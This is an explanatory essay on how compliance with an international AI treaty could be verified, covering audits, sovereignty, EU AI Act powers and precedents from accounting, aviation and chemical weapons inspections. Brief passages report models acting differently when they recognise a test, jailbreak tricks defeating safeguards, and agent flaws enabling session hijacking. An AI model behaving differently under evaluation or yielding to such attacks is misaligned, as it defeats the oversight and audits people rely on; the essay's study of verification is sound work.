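Developers publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests collecting such documents in a public database, along with patents, research papers and shipping records. The IAEA has a similar database for nuclear activities, which it updates twice a day. Krawec argues that the database would avoid problems of sovereignty because nobody needs a government's permission to read public documents. However, it would omit anything that developers kept secret.

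Queries provide independent evidence, but they can cover only a tiny share of what users might type. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they won't if an attacker is searching for a phrasing that works.

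Auditors ask for a version of the model without safeguards because safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute this kind of access in 2025, and the institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

Auditors can use records and interviews to check whether the developer follows its policies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff how those decisions were really made. With access to training data and code, auditors can also look for any stage of training that the developer did not disclose.

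Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most sensitive item in an audit because anyone who copies them has the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks technical material such as weights and logs as the highest security risk, but notes that an audit without it gives no assurance about the model itself. Having auditors view the material in a secure room or on a locked-down computer can reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tested a system in which neither side sees the other's secrets, though only on small models not in commercial use.

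### What a clean result leaves open

A test can miss an ability because the tester didn't know how to bring it out. A better prompt, more computing time or extra software tools may let the same model do something it failed to do in the audit. An audit is therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. But such access can help, because it allows experiments that an auditor limited to queries could not run. For example, in 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

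A developer can also show the auditor the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies have many models at once, including internal research versions and versions for particular customers. An auditor could correctly find that the public product is safe while a more dangerous model runs elsewhere in the company.

One proposal grades audits into four levels by how much deception each could detect. A first-level audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. A second-level audit costs $1 million or more and can catch sloppy work and selective reporting, but not determined concealment. The third level adds white-box access and several years of monitoring. Only the fourth is meant to be "treaty-grade", able to detect deliberate cheating by a well-funded organisation.

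The fourth level would include hardware attestation and short-notice visits to buildings. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Auditors would still need the measures in the previous sections to establish that no other model existed.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish the weights of their models. A foreign government can then download a model, run it on its own computers and remove its safeguards, without asking the developer or the developer's government.

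In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. China lost no sovereignty, since no American official entered the country or gained a right to demand anything there. DeepSeek had already published the models' weights, so the test exposed none of the company's secrets.

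Testing published weights is the easiest kind of foreign audit to arrange, but the testers don't get the training data, internal records or any models that the company has not published. A treaty that relied on published weights would also give developers a reason to stop publishing them.

### Who has the authority to audit

Someone has to give auditors access to models that remain private. The table applies the five questions to four possible access arrangements, from the perspective of the state where the developer is based.

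| | Voluntary testing with a government institute | National regulator | Foreign or supranational regulator | International audit of the national regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westphalian sovereignty | Unchanged while the company can refuse | Unchanged | Reduced if its demands apply inside the state | Small loss |
| Interdependence sovereignty | Unchanged unless data go abroad | Unchanged | Weaker if it can require data or weights to leave the country | Little change, since company data can stay at home |
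| Domestic sovereignty | Government learns more but gains no power | Stronger | Mixed, since companies answer to a second authority | Stronger if the state must build a capable regulator |
| International legal sovereignty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recognition unchanged, but the state may not have consented | Unchanged if the state agrees by treaty |
| Information exposure | What the company agrees to show | Potentially everything, but to its own government | Potentially everything, to foreign officials | Regulator's files and some company records |

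The American and British institutes began with voluntary testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the UK institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

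British officials have examined unreleased American models without a treaty. Because the developers can refuse, the United States gives up no Westphalian sovereignty, but another state could not rely on this kind of access to verify an agreement. Several American companies agreed to hire outside auditors under a 2026 White House accord, but this doesn't give foreign governments any rights either.

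A national regulator can compel access to AI models, but some audits cross borders because a rival state may not accept the regulator's findings. If China's regulator announced that every Chinese model complied with a treaty, the United States would want to know how it had reached that conclusion.

### Europe's powers over foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models to the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for these companies through its AI Office. Three articles give the Commission progressively stronger powers.

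Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can demand a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can hire independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can request safety measures, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

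*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that company employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it sees initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. The maximum fine, which under *Article 101* also applies to ignored information requests, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

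These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of recalling models, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response.

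By late November, the publicly reported steps were still requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, to ensure that stronger steps follow these requests, from evaluations up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked the EU to develop ways to check companies' claims about compute and test results. The Commission is still working out how to conduct the most intrusive evaluations. Its *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period.

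Staffing may limit audits more than the law does. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Audits affect the sovereignty of France and the United States differently. France agreed by treaty to let EU institutions make binding decisions, and the Commission now need only consult a board of member states before evaluating a French developer such as Mistral. France has given up some Westphalian sovereignty in return for a say in how the EU treats models from other countries.

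The United States made no such agreement. American developers that want European customers must still answer to the European Commission, much as a Malaysian data centre with American chips must answer to the US government. The loss of sovereignty is limited because the Commission can't enter a building in California by force, and a company can leave the European market. The US government could also obstruct an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may already restrict which foreign nationals can see certain technical information. China once went much further to stop American regulators from inspecting its accountants.

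### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Foreign firms also had to be inspected, including those in China that audited Chinese companies.

Beijing objected that inspections by a foreign regulator on Chinese soil would breach its sovereignty and that auditors' working papers might contain state secrets. Rules issued in 2009 required the papers to stay in mainland China and gave Chinese regulators the main role in on-site inspections. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, barred foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also barred people and companies from sending documents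 about securities business out of the country without official approval.

For years the United States let Chinese companies keep their listings anyway. That changed after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed in April 2020 that employees had fabricated sales worth about $310 million. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required a ban on trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later cut this to two years. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections, which put around 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

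The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB said it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, keep the information they needed and interview anyone involved in the audits. They could view some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not copy it.

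China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, emphasising that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true. The PCAOB got the evidence it wanted, and China could say that no foreign regulator was operating alone on its territory.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December 2022, the board announced that it had gained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. In November 2023, it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million over cheating in internal training tests.

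China gave up some Westphalian sovereignty, since a foreign board can now inspect and punish Chinese firms. The managed procedures limited the loss without making the inspections useless. The threat of delisting made the agreement partly coercive, in Gruber's sense.

Delisting offered a separate solution to the secrecy objection. Two weeks before the protocol, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving would keep their future audit papers out of American hands, though neither government gave this as the reason. An AI treaty could not allow similar withdrawals, because a state could use them to keep its most dangerous models from being inspected.

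The pressure that worked in 2022 would also be weaker for AI. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and the United States didn't have to let China inspect American accountants in return. China is unlikely to open its unreleased models on those terms. The episode is better evidence of which procedures China can accept than of how to persuade it to negotiate.

### Reading rooms for source code

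To win sales, technology companies have offered foreign governments controlled access to their secrets. Microsoft's Government Security Program, started in 2003, lets approved officials read the source code of Windows and other products under strict conditions. Russia and China were among the first to join. Microsoft later opened "transparency centres" for these reviews, including one in Beijing in 2016.

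Huawei accepted closer scrutiny in Britain. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the code in its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, but British intelligence officials oversaw its work, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior official published annual reports.

The centre was good at finding faults. In 2019 the board reported serious problems in how Huawei wrote software and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The reviewers had persistent difficulty showing that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. AI auditors have the same problem, though they can reduce it by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights they examined with one taken from the model in use.

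Neither arrangement took authority away from the company's home government. Microsoft and Huawei chose to show their code, and the reviewing governments gained no rights in the United States or China. Britain also kept the power to exclude Huawei, and in July 2020 it ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made Huawei's future chip supplies uncertain.

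A reading room for AI would need powerful computers, because nobody can learn what a model does by reading its weights, so auditors would have to run it. The host could let foreign auditors run agreed tests on a machine that keeps the weights inside, as in the neutral data centre described earlier. This reduces the exposure of the weights, but the auditors still have to trust that the developer supplied the right model.

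### Auditing the regulator

Compliance checks in international aviation keep foreign officials further from companies. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), begins by recognising every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Each state licenses its own pilots, airlines and aircraft, and since 1999 ICAO has audited all its members to check whether they do this properly.

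ICAO's auditors look at a state's aviation laws, the number and training of its inspectors, and how it deals with safety problems. They may visit airlines to see how supervision works in practice, but they are judging the government. ICAO can publish its findings, including a warning called a "significant safety concern", but it can't ground an aircraft or dismiss an official.

Publishing audit findings can put strong pressure on a state, as it did in Thailand. After an audit in early 2015 found weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO issued a public warning that June. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Thailand lost a little Westphalian sovereignty because outsiders had influenced a domestic institution,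 but it gained domestic sovereignty because its government became better able to regulate its airlines.

A powerful state can still make its own judgement when there is an international audit. The United States runs a separate programme that rates foreign aviation authorities, and it bars airlines from adding American routes if their country has a poor rating. It downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and restored the top rating in 2025.

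In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify that states, rather than companies or models, meet common standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Belfield similarly proposes an agency that monitors national regulators.

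No international body to monitor AI safety exists yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs an initiative to create one, which Finland and Norway lead and 20 other countries have signed. The United States has resisted international regulation.

This approach exposes fewer company secrets, since the international auditors mainly need the regulator's files. But a regulator can look competent on paper and still miss a serious problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the world's most experienced regulators, left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

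The aviation system also relies on governments wanting their own aircraft to be safe. A government racing to build a more powerful AI model might want its regulator to overlook a violation. International auditors would therefore have to choose models themselves and watch the regulator repeat some of its tests on them. The regulator could run those tests on its own premises and withhold the weights from the auditors, which would preserve most of the advantage of auditing the state instead of the company.

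## National laws that make companies comply

An international body can audit a national regulator only if that regulator has some power over AI companies. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a company usually has no duties under it until its own government creates them. This matters for frontier AI because private companies own most of the chips and models and keep most of the records. INF inspectors mostly counted government missiles on government bases, while an AI inspector in Virginia would ask to see property that belongs to Amazon or Google.

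The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem because it covers civilian plants. The Congressional Research Service (2002) called the convention's verification system the most intrusive of any arms control treaty. The United States joined in April 1997 without a law specifying what chemical companies had to report. Both houses of Congress passed a bill that year, but it failed because the Senate did not vote on a rider the House had added. The arms control researcher Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that companies had accepted the treaty's burdens but had no guidelines for meeting them. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* that October, eighteen months after the country joined.

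### Five powers a government needs

To comply with an AI treaty that limits training, a government must be able to:

- find out who owns large clusters, since it can't declare chips it doesn't know about
- demand purchase records, training logs and test results, and punish companies that falsify them
- admit inspectors to private premises, even if the owner objects
- protect the trade secrets that companies hand over
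- stop a prohibited training run

The last power has to work quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours, so a court order that took a week would come too late.

By 2024, some governments had begun to build these powers. Belfield groups the duties they were placing on AI companies into four kinds: giving notice of frontier training runs, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. Belfield expects these duties to grow stricter, so a company that now only gives notice of a training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. Companies that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. That threat is strongest before a company has its chips. A government would need other powers over a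 company that already had enough.

Companies also own chips abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, only Malaysia can let inspectors into the building, but the United States may find it easier to make the parent company hand over its records. A treaty would have to assign each duty to one of the two governments, because otherwise each might assume that the other was checking.

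### More power for the state

Verification therefore seems to require more domestic sovereignty. A government gains control over its largest clusters by registering and inspecting them, whether or not foreigners later check its work.

The treaty would dictate how the government used its new powers. The government would be able to stop a training run, but it would also have to stop one by a company it wanted to help. This loss of choice comes from the limit on training, since a government that accepted the same limit without verification would have the same obligation and less ability to meet it.

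A more serious problem is that passing a law does not give a state the capacity to carry it out. Smithson reports that in late 1997, roughly 30 of the more than 100 members of the chemical weapons treaty had not submitted their first declarations. Most had little experience with declarations or inspections. A state like this gains domestic sovereignty only if it hires people who can do the work.

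Giving the state more power can also harm its residents. Officials checking a limit on AI training might search offices, read internal messages and question staff. MIRI's draft treaty would go further by restricting research into better training methods. A researcher can work on an algorithm at home with a notebook, so enforcing that restriction could mean monitoring individuals as well as data centres.

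Countries would also have to limit what researchers publish, which is difficult in the United States. In 1979 a federal judge ordered a magazine, *The Progressive*, not to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The case suggests that limits on publishing AI research would be challenged in court and might fail to keep the information secret even if courts upheld them.

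Laws that implement treaties can also be applied more broadly than their drafters expected. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 chemical weapons act against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman whose husband had had an affair. Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the other woman's car door and mailbox, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such a local crime.

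A president could also abuse the power to halt training runs by using it to punish a critic or spare an ally. Congress could reduce that risk by defining precisely which runs are prohibited, making emergency orders expire within days and letting companies appeal quickly to a judge.

None of these burdens is a loss of sovereignty. A company that turns an inspector away relies on rights that its own state recognises. Those rights limit what officials may do, but they are part of the state's authority structures. The United States has domestic sovereignty even though its police need warrants, but it would have less if companies could ignore those warrants.

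Rights can also make verification more reliable. A government with complete control over its companies could order them to hide a violation, but hiding it is harder where employees can safely report wrongdoing and newspapers can print what they learn.

### Warrants for chemical inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for an Idaho plumbing and electrical company that had refused to admit a workplace safety inspector without a warrant. But the Court said an inspector could get a warrant without evidence that the particular company had broken the law, as long as a reasonable, neutral plan was used to choose which businesses to inspect. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as alcohol and firearms, but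 AI companies have not faced that kind of regulation.

Congress followed the same approach for chemical plants in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the government should notify the plant's owner in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. It then asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". In that case, the government applies for an administrative warrant.

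The judge must issue this warrant promptly if the government shows that the site is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it properly, and that the visit would stay within certain limits. For many types of plant, the limits are one inspection a year at any site and 20 a year across the country. The government does not have to suspect the owner of anything. A similar cap for AI would be too low if there were many sites. With 100 declared data centres and 20 random inspections a year, each site would have an 80% chance of no visit in a given year.

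A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause and describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

The law also protects companies during the visit. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. A separate agreement for a site can list computers, records and areas that are off limits. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team. Staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to, which helps keep the visit from becoming a general search for violations. Companies can also sue the US government for certain losses that inspectors cause.

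Congress could reuse much of this for data centres, but it would have to change the rule on research data. The logs of a training run are research data, and inspectors would need them to check a limit on training.

The warrant system also protects Westphalian sovereignty. The State Department must authorise every inspection, and if an owner resists, an American judge issues the order. The treaty gives the OPCW's inspectors a right to enter, but they never use force or give orders to an American company.

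### How far American exemptions weakened the treaty

Congress added two exemptions to these procedures. The president may refuse a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. No one may send a sample collected during an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States.

The warrant rules probably did the least damage. The treaty lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it gives inspectors access, and warrants for routine inspections are nearly automatic. Requiring probable cause for a challenge inspection is more of a problem. Another government might suspect a site because of a satellite image or a source it won't reveal, and an American judge might find that insufficient. The United States could not then admit the inspectors without violating its constitution.

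The president's power to refuse inspections is harder to defend. Smithson argued that it directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory, and that other countries would exploit the same loophole. The U.S. Senate (1997) had itself declared, in its conditions for ratification, that the treaty served American interests only if every member complied strictly.

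No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to refuse one, and it is impossible to say how much harm the exemption has done in practice. At the least, it gives other governments less reason to think that a request to inspect an American site would succeed.

The ban on exporting samples affects fewer cases, because inspectors carry their own equipment and rarely need outside analysis. But outside analysis is most valuable when the accusation is serious. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain let the OPCW send samples to independent laboratories, which confirmed the British findings. If a similar dispute arose in the United States, other governments would have to trust an analysis done there.

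For AI, a ban on taking model weights or training logs abroad need not do much harm, since inspectors could check the data against hashes on site. But a presidential veto would do more damage than it has done to the chemical treaty, because a president would be most likely to close the most worrying buildings to inspectors.

### Why chemical companies agreed and drug companies objected

The American chemical industry helped make the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention workable. Its trade association advised the negotiators for years and opened plants for trial inspections, which helped shape the rules on confidential information. It also lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

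The industry had commercial reasons to support the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate also made the president certify every year that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies.

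By contrast, the American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine inspections of its plants for biological weapons, fearing that inspectors could learn valuable secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and governments tried to negotiate one from 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. American officials also argued that the inspections would endanger biodefence work and would not catch determined cheats.

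The difference between the two industries makes sense. A visitor can't easily carry away the design of a chemical plant but might learn a great deal from a small sample of a company's microbes. The proposed biological system also offered drug companies no trade advantage comparable to the one chemical companies stood to keep.

AI companies are more like drug companies in that a competitor could copy their most valuable property. However, Belfield thinks international governance could focus on five to ten companies. With so few, it would be practical to consult each one and test inspections in its buildings before the treaty is final. Governments could also offer a commercial reward by making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Without measures like these, the companies might lobby against inspections as the drug industry did.

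### American oversight and the White House accord

The United States began building a national reporting system in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rules. American export officials now collect more information about some chips in Malaysia than about chips in US states such as Virginia.

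The main federal safety arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
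2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, said its terms amount to telling companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

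In December the companies promised to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must also announce by then how they will introduce the controls, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by that date too. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

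The government may soon learn more about what goes wrong, because its AI task force plans a system through which companies would give early warning of hacks, breaches and other problems. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October.

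A system like this protects companies less than it seems to. A law would define what they had to report, what the penalty was and how they could appeal. Under the accord, an administration unhappy with a company could pressure it without meeting any of those standards.

For a treaty, the larger problem is that the accord covers too little. Microsoft and Amazon, which operate some of the world's largest data centres, did not sign it. It also doesn't require anyone to report chips or training compute, admit foreign inspectors or stop a training run.

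### China's registration and licensing rules

China has more formal control over AI companies, but it designed its rules mainly for services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing works much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully launch the service without approval, which officials can withhold. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services.

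The tests focus heavily on a model's answers to users. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a random sample had to be acceptable. The tests do little to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The measures also let officials inspect registered services and make companies explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, a power that their American counterparts lack. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. But the measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for internal use without filing it. They also set no threshold for training compute, although Belfield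 notes that a draft Chinese AI law did.

The government has other ways to find large clusters. Big data centres need an energy review before construction, and state-owned telecoms companies run many of them. In May 2025 the industry ministry announced a plan to connect the country's public computing centres and give their resources standard identifiers.

Beijing could almost certainly stop a training run. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest to date. But this control makes outside checks more important, because Chinese companies would also find it hard to refuse an order to conceal a run.

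### Which national records could support a treaty

An international body could use some of what both governments already collect, provided they agreed to share it.

| National record | What an international body could learn | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| American export records | Where some American chips went | Chips in the United States and chips made in China |
| Audits under the White House accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | Chips, compute and a right to see the audits |
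| Planned American incident reports | Which models have behaved dangerously | Evidence about models that caused no incident |
| Chinese model filings | Which public models exist and who runs them | Unreleased models and the compute used in training |
| Chinese energy reviews | Where large data centres are | What the chips are doing |

The export records and energy reviews would be the most useful for checking a state's declaration of its chips. If China's planners had approved 100 megawatts of power for a data centre that China did not declare, inspectors would have a clear reason to visit the site. Model filings could similarly show which developers should have declared a training run.

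The accord's audits are a poor substitute for verification, because the companies choose the auditors and the results go to the companies' own boards. The audits could still train people who later work for a national inspectorate, and the minimum standards due in January might give that inspectorate a first set of records to request. Incident reports would mainly help an international body decide which models to examine.

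The United States and China would need new laws before they could share much of this information. American officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. China requires official approval to give data stored in the country to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency, and a licence to export certain AI technologies. A treaty could require both governments to make exceptions for an international inspectorate. But neither government has a complete record of the compute used in each large training run, so they would also have to collect that information before they could share it.

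## Who decides on violations and rule changes

Suppose the United States and China agree to share these records, and an international body then notices that a Chinese data centre draws twice as much power as its declared chips could use. There may be an innocent explanation, so someone has to decide whether to send inspectors, whether their findings amount to a violation, and how to respond if they do. Someone also has to decide when to change the treaty's limits, which will go out of date as developers find more efficient ways to train models.

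A verification body can hold five separate powers, and a treaty can grant some of them without the others.

| Power | Example | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Receiving chip registers and sensor readings | Little, because outsiders only observe |
| Ordering an inspection | Sending a team to a suspect site | Some control over who enters its territory |
| Declaring a violation | Ruling that a training run broke the limit | The final say on whether it has kept its promises |
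| Changing technical rules | Lowering the limit on training compute | The final say on laws it must enforce at home |
| Imposing penalties | Ordering a state to surrender chips | The ability to refuse a punishment lawfully |

The last three powers require giving up the most Westphalian sovereignty because a state delegates to the body the power to make decisions that bind it without its fresh consent. A state that joined voluntarily keeps its international legal sovereignty, but other members can now outvote it under a procedure it may have accepted many years earlier.

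The power to declare a violation matters even without the power to impose a penalty, because a declaration can give other governments grounds to act. This power is larger when the rules are vague. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical weapons inspector checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Honest experts can easily disagree about that. A government that expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to prefer limits on chips and FLOP, which inspectors can count.

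### How existing bodies vote

The IAEA's board has 35 member states. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. The board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, suspend its technical aid and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

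This division of powers makes it much easier to declare a violation than to punish one. Iran's undeclared nuclear sites became public in August 2002. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, with Russia and China among the three against. Rost notes that this finding came years after the violations, and that permanent members of the Security Council can protect their allies from the consequences.

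Voting rules also determine how easily a body can order an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so 11 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Under the unratified test-ban treaty, by contrast, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours. An earlier draft required a simple majority, but China pressed for a higher threshold and the negotiators settled on 30. If 40% of each council favoured an inspection and the rest opposed it, a chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but a nuclear test inspection would not.

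Abstentions matter because many governments would rather not take sides between powerful countries. An abstention helps an inspection go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, but has the same effect as a vote against it under the test-ban rule. The IAEA's 2025 finding on Iran had the support of 54% of the board's members, so it would have failed under the 59% threshold that the test-ban treaty sets.

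A treaty body may also gain new powers after a state has joined. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and the following month Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. But Russia had no veto among the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to have the OPCW identify the attackers instead. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. A government considering an AI treaty should therefore check both the body's initial powers and who can expand them.

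### The Baruch Plan and Euratom

The United States proposed a much stronger body in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other nuclear work. States that broke the rules would be sure to face punishment, and Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

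Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its nuclear programme to an authority in which America's allies had a majority. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then arrange controls. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

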